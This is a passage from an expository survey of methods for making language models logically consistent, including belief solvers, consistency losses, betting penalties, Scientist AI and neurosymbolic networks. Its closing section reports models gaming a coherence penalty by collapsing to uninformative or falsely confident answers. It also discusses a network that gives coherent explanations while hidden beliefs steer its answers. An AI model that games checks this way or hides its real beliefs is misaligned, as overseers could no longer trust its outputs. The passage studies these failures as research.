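The solver changes only the stored labels, not the network's weights, so the model's direct answer will still be that a pine is a vertebrate. The improved beliefs belong to the whole system of model, database and solver.

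With the solver, the answers obeyed 96.0% of the applicable rules, up from 72.5%. Every statement on the list gets a label, so a consequence that isn't accepted is labeled false, which breaks a rule. Labels that broke no rule would therefore be consistent and closed over the list, relative to the rules supplied.

Accuracy also rose, from 69.3 to 85.8 on F1, a measure that is high only if the system accepts most of the true statements and few false ones. The model's errors help explain the gain. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. The false ones included "A poodle is a bathroom." When two of its answers clashed, the error was therefore probably a "yes" that should have been a "no", and rules that exclude one category from another are good for finding such errors. The solver could also introduce errors. It overturned the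 model's correct belief that a rat is not a cat, because many weak rules, based on traits such as having a tail and catching mice, together outweighed a strong one.

Kassner and colleagues also tried adding the model's earlier answers to its prompt as reminders. Without a reminder, the model answered that swallows have gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. Reminders change the model's current answer but not its stored beliefs. They can also spread a mistake, as when the model answered that a poodle is not a dog after the reminder "a poodle is not a mammal".

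People had to supply the rules for BeliefBank. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, a system that gets the rules from the model itself. REFLEX asks the model why each possible answer to a question might be true, then asks for reasons for those reasons. It also asks whether the model accepts each statement and each inference. One model accepted that heating ice will melt it, that melting ice results in a puddle, and that these two statements imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, yet it denied the conclusion. The solver changed the conclusion to true.

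On three sets of science questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 86–88% to about 96%, but accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point. The comparison with BeliefBank is loose because the models and questions differed. Still, an obvious reason for the contrast is that BeliefBank's rules brought in outside knowledge, whereas REFLEX could only compare the model's beliefs with one another. When the model was confident and wrong, the solver kept the error. For example, the model strongly believed that river deltas are reservoirs and that a reservoir can always provide fresh water, so the solver overturned its correct belief that deltas cannot.

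A similar repair adjusts probabilities. Dragonevskiy took the probabilities that a small model gave to related statements and moved them to the nearest coherent set. For statements and their negations, the share of correct verdicts rose from 53% to 61%. For the same claim in two formats, it fell from 50% to 47%. Suppose a true claim gets 0.6 in one format and 0.2 in the other. Moving both to 0.4 improves the total Brier score from 0.80 to 0.72, but the first verdict becomes wrong and the second stays wrong.

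### Penalties for broken rules

One way to train a network to be consistent is to add a loss term that grows when its answers break a rule. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (Garcez and Odense, 2025) calls this soft encoding, because the network tends to follow the rule but may satisfy it only partly when it conflicts with the data.

Diego Calanzone, Stefano Teso and Antonio Vergari (2024) trained language models this way in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*. Their loss is small when the model's probabilities make it likely that a rule holds. For "if A then B", with probabilities a and b treated as independent, it is

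loss = −log(1 − a(1 − b))

Suppose a rule says that a implies b, and a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a and 0.5 to b. If a and b are treated as independent, the rule holds with probability 0.55, and the loss, the negative log of that probability, is 0.60. Raising b to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.09, but lowering a to 0.1 reduces it to 0.05. The model can therefore satisfy the rule by assigning a low probability to a true premise, so training needs facts as well as rules. Calanzone and colleagues trained with both and found that consistency also improved on facts similar to those in training.

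This loss also penalises uncertainty when the probabilities are coherent. If a and b are both 0.5, the loss is 0.29, and the model can reduce it by becoming more certain. Adding the incoherence score, which is based on bets, to the training loss avoids this. Andrews proposes this but reports no experiments with it. The score is zero when a and b are both 0.5. If the rule is certain, a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, a bettor who splits the stake between betting against A and betting on B can guarantee a profit of 0.2 per unit.

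Both kinds of loss make a model approximately consistent on the rules and statements used in training. They provide closure only in the sense that the model, when asked about a consequence of its beliefs, should not give it too low a probability.

Deductive Closure Training, by Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues (2024), aims more directly at closure. It prompts a language model to write statements that follow from or contradict a set of seed documents. It then has the model estimate how likely each statement is to be true, chooses the most probable consistent set of true and false labels, and fine-tunes the model on the statements labeled true. Given a seed document that says Oslo is in Norway, the model might write "Oslo is in Europe", which goes into the training text, and "Oslo is in Sweden", which does not. In effect, the method uses corrections like BeliefBank's to change the network.

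When the seed facts came from a trusted source, accuracy in checking facts and generating text rose by 3% to 26% on three datasets, one of which tests the reversal curse. When the model wrote its own seed facts, accuracy in checking facts rose by 12% on one dataset. The method covers only the consequences that the model writes down, and the model may store each as a separate fact. If someone later changes a seed fact, its consequences may not change, as with the edited models that learned extra facts without learning to draw conclusions.

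### Training against a bettor

In September 2026 Dragonevskiy reported a series of experiments with a betting penalty, mostly on Qwen2.5-1.5B. One group of models trained only to answer factual questions correctly. Another trained on the same questions and also paid a penalty equal to the profit of the best available bet. The bettor could use a statement and its negation, or one statement in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. If the two probabilities are p and q, the guaranteed profits per unit staked are

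|p + q − 1| / 2 for a statement and its negation

|p − q| / 2 for two formats

The first experiment trained four models with the penalty. On new statements, the profit from negation was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained only on facts. But two of the four models had collapsed and did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Probing their answers revealed two ways a model could avoid losing bets without learning which statements were true. It could give every statement a probability of 0.5, so that p and q always added up to 1 and never differed between formats. Or it could give extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

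The next experiment added a calibration term that penalised the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 or 0) for statements in the bets whose truth was known. The term did not apply to statements about invented things, since 0.5 is a sensible probability for those. The table gives averages over runs. Transitivity is the pattern in "Hob is taller than Nob, Nob is taller than Cob, so Hob is taller than Cob", and no bet in training used it.

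| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and bets | Facts, bets and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Profit from transitivity | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
| Factual questions right | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Chain questions right | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

The "facts and bets" column comes from the first experiment, and the other columns come from the second. Eight of the ten models trained with all three terms passed the stability test. Of the remaining two, one had clearly deteriorated and the other missed the required score by one percentage point.

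The calibration term probably explains the improvement, but the second experiment also reduced the betting penalty's weight and kept the best version of each model from several points in training. Four further models trained at the original weight did not collapse, so the lower weight does not explain the improvement. Choosing the best version may still have helped.

Dragonevskiy also trained models with the calibration term but without the bets. The profit from negation fell to 0.118, so calibration explains part of the improvement there. Calibration did not improve agreement between formats, where the profit was 0.137. The gain in that agreement came from the bets, which add a comparison between contexts. According to the two-author theorem, ordinary training lacks this comparison.

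The results for transitivity are the best evidence that the gain extends to untrained patterns. Training on facts alone made the models less coherent on transitivity, and adding bets on simpler patterns more than reversed this loss in all ten runs. But the profits were small throughout, and the training bets used the same relations as the transitivity tests, such as "higher than". On another untrained pattern, statements joined by "and", models in the first experiment finished about where they started, at 0.07.

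Training for accuracy alone does not always reduce coherence. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for correct forecasts of real events and found that its forecasts also became harder to exploit. Forecasting may differ from short factual questions in this respect, because a good forecaster has to assign sensible probabilities to events that are still undecided.

The full method had much the same effect on Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Its profit from two formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and its accuracy on facts rose slightly. With Qwen2.5-7B, profit from negation fell to zero, but one of four models collapsed. Putting less weight on the bets, or more on calibration, prevented this in four further runs.

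In these experiments a formula supplied the best bet, which requires knowing in advance how the statements are related. Dragonevskiy therefore replaced the formula with a small network that had to find profitable bets. The network chose from four genuine bets and four decoys, in which the two statements had no real logical connection. Its inputs were the prices and some surface features, such as whether a sentence contained a negation. By the end it put 75% of its stakes on genuine bets, and the language model became as coherent as it had with the formula. Nobody has yet shown that this works on ordinary text, where no template guarantees how two sentences are related.

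The method makes a model consistent on pairs of statements. It could extend to closure if the bettor also used rules of inference, since a model that assigns high probability to the premises and low probability to the conclusion would lose money.

### The objective of Scientist AI

All these methods add coherence to a model that learned from ordinary text. LawZero, a research non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes to make coherence part of the main training target. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor, which returns the probability of a statement y given a context x.

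The target for this probability is a Bayesian posterior. One starts with a prior distribution P₀ over possible causal explanations of the world, which favours simpler ones, and conditions it on the training data D:

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

Training minimises an objective J. Bengio and colleagues require J to be zero for the posterior and positive for any other Predictor, a condition that many formulas could meet. Because the posterior is a single probability distribution, a Predictor that matched it would be coherent across every question it could take. It would also be logically closed, because it would assign probability 1 to whatever follows from the data and the context, however long the deduction. This is logical omniscience again, and Bengio and colleagues accept that a real Predictor would only come close, to a degree that depends on its computing power.

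Scientist AI would also change the form of the training data. An ordinary language model learns to reproduce the sentence "Coffee stunts growth," whereas Scientist AI's data would record that a certain author wrote it at a certain place and date. If another author wrote the opposite, the two records would still be consistent, because both authors did write the words attributed to them. Whether coffee stunts growth is a separate, unobserved statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the relevant evidence. Suppose the prior probability is 0.5, and one author says yes and another says no, each independently right 80% of the time. The two reports cancel out and the posterior is 0.5, regardless of who asks or in what style. This would remove the conflict in the two-author theorem, provided that the Predictor learned to treat the unobserved statement as a claim about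 coffee.

A second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the data. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and can average over them to reach its answer. If its direct answer differs from this average, it violates the law of total probability and the objective penalises it. An explanation that sounds plausible but does not support its conclusion should incur a penalty for the same reason.

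The case for this design is so far theoretical. Bengio and colleagues prove that confident mistakes, such as giving a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior gives it less than 0.9, become vanishingly rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask, and the result follows almost immediately from that. They report no trained Predictor, and they describe what rewriting the data must achieve without giving a complete algorithm for it. As an early implementation of this kind of objective, they cite Tristan Deleu and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to approximate a posterior over small causal graphs rather than statements in natural language.

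A trained Predictor would also have to improve on a fairly strong baseline, since the best of the models Potash tested came close to obeying the law of total probability without this objective.

### Networks whose states encode formulas

Neurosymbolic researchers combine neural networks with explicit logic, and some set the weights so that the network satisfies given formulas from the start. Tran and Garcez (2023) do this with a two-layer network in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning and Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. One layer has a unit for each proposition, which is 1 for true and 0 for false, and the other has hidden units. Each combination of values has an energy, and the network tends to move towards low-energy states.

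Let A be "acetone is flammable" and B be "acetone may not go near the furnace". The rule "if A then B" holds in two separate cases: A and B are both true, or A is false. Each case gets a hidden unit, h₁ and h₂, and the energy is

E = −h₁(A + B − 1.5) − h₂(0.5 − A)

For given values of A and B, each hidden unit takes whichever value, 0 or 1, makes the energy lower.

| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Energy | Does the rule hold? |
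|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | yes |

The energy is lowest exactly when the rule holds. Fixing A at 1 should make the network settle with B at 1, and fixing B at 0 should make it settle with A at 0. If A is fixed at 0, B can settle at 0 or 1.

Tran and Garcez prove that the same construction works for every formula of propositional logic. If the formulas are consistent, the lowest-energy states are the truth assignments that satisfy them all. These states correspond to the possible worlds in Hintikka's model, so the resulting beliefs are consistent and closed over all the propositions that have a unit. If the formulas contradict each other, no state satisfies them all, but in the version built from a list of "or" statements, the lowest-energy states satisfy as many of the statements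 as possible. The network's own dynamics therefore do roughly the same job as BeliefBank's external solver.

The guarantee is about which states have the lowest energy. The network still has to find those states by repeated random sampling, which can be slow. In one test on formulas with about a billion possible assignments, it found every solution after searching less than 0.75% of those assignments. These formulas had a simple form, in which certain propositions must all be true and at least one of the others must be true. The networks could also find solutions to harder problems, but less efficiently than dedicated solvers. Checking consistency is NP-complete in general, and encoding the problem in a network does not make it easier.

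Size is another limit. Each "or" statement needs as many hidden units as it has parts, and a general rule has to be written out as a list of its instances. With 1,000 places, the containment rule has about a billion instances, each with three parts, so it would take about three billion hidden units. Somebody also has to list every proposition beforehand, so unlike a language model, these networks can't answer questions about things that nobody listed.

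The network can also learn from data, but this may undo the guarantee. Garcez and Odense warn that knowledge set directly in the weights can disappear during training, and no theorem guarantees that even useful rules will survive. Rules built into the architecture are safer because they hold whatever the weights are. A common example is an output layer that selects exactly one category. If the categories are continents, the network can't place Oslo in both Europe and Asia in one answer. A similar layer in language models makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, but the probabilities of answering "yes" to a statement and "yes" to its negation need not add up to 1, because they come from different prompts.

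Garcez and Odense also describe a proof that the computation of a transformer, the kind of network in most language models, can be written as a formula in an extended first-order logic. This does not show that language models are logically consistent, because the formula only describes how the network gets from input to output. A transformer that outputs "yes" for both a statement and its negation has such a formula too.

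### Learning to pass the check

Training rewards any change that lowers the penalty, whether or not it improves the model's beliefs. For example, the collapsed models passed the bettor's test while getting worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones.

A model may even pass a coherence test without being trained to. Before doing any training of his own, Dragonevskiy found that Qwen2.5-7B had a typical incoherence score of only 0.0001 over several simple patterns. But the model was also nearly certain of almost everything, which makes many rules easy to satisfy. For every pattern, at least nine in ten of its answers were above about 95% or below about 5%. Another model, SmolLM3-3B, was much more confident about real things than about invented ones, as one would hope. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence did not keep it coherent when it was asked which of two mountains was higher or which of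 two rivers was longer. On those questions, a bettor could typically guarantee a profit of between 0.43 and 0.48 per unit staked, close to the maximum of 0.5.

A consistent model can still be wrong, so the usual remedy is to combine the consistency check with a test of accuracy. Andrews says that coherence can't replace other training signals, and the calibration term shows how much difference another signal can make. But calibration needs statements already known to be true or false. On other subjects, a model could still become consistent by adopting false beliefs that agree with each other.

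Rules about categories leave a similar loophole, which Garcez and Odense call a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a warehouse model learns that neither flammable nor corrosive goods may go near the furnace, and training checks only where the model puts the goods. A model that swapped the two categories would still satisfy the rule. Only a rule that treats them differently, such as one that keeps corrosive goods off metal shelves, would reveal the mistake.

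Another possibility is that the model has only learned to reverse its answer when a statement contains the Russian for "it is not the case that", the phrase used for negations in training. Dragonevskiy tested this on Phi-3.5-mini with a phrase that had not appeared in training, "it is false that". The profit from negation was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for models trained only on facts, so most of the improvement carried over to the new phrase. With the familiar phrase it was nearly zero, so part of the improvement did depend on the wording.

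It is harder to tell whether the beliefs changed or only the answers. Dragonevskiy read the probabilities from the first word of each answer and did not probe the activations. Laubrock's experiments on negation showed that fine-tuning can change the beliefs or only the answers. Either would satisfy an insurer that has to honour its quotes, but if only the answers changed, the internal states that an inspector reads with a probe might be as inconsistent as before.

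Bengio and colleagues consider the more troubling possibility that a network gives coherent explanations while hidden beliefs steer its answers. They reply that the Explainer has to put its reasons into words, that those reasons have to be probable according to the Predictor, and that a long series of slanted answers would raise the training loss. They concede that the network could still have internal states that it never states. Their reply also holds only to the extent that training covers the questions on which the answers are slanted.

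The engineer can at least avoid judging her model by the test it trained on. Andrews suggests having a second model propose new problems based on earlier results, and wording each problem in several ways. The engineer could also keep some kinds of rule out of training. For example, she could train the warehouse model on negations and rules about flammable goods, then test it on rules about corrosive ones. She could also change a rule and check whether the model changes what it infers from that rule. A model that had only learned to give matching answers would probably fail that test.
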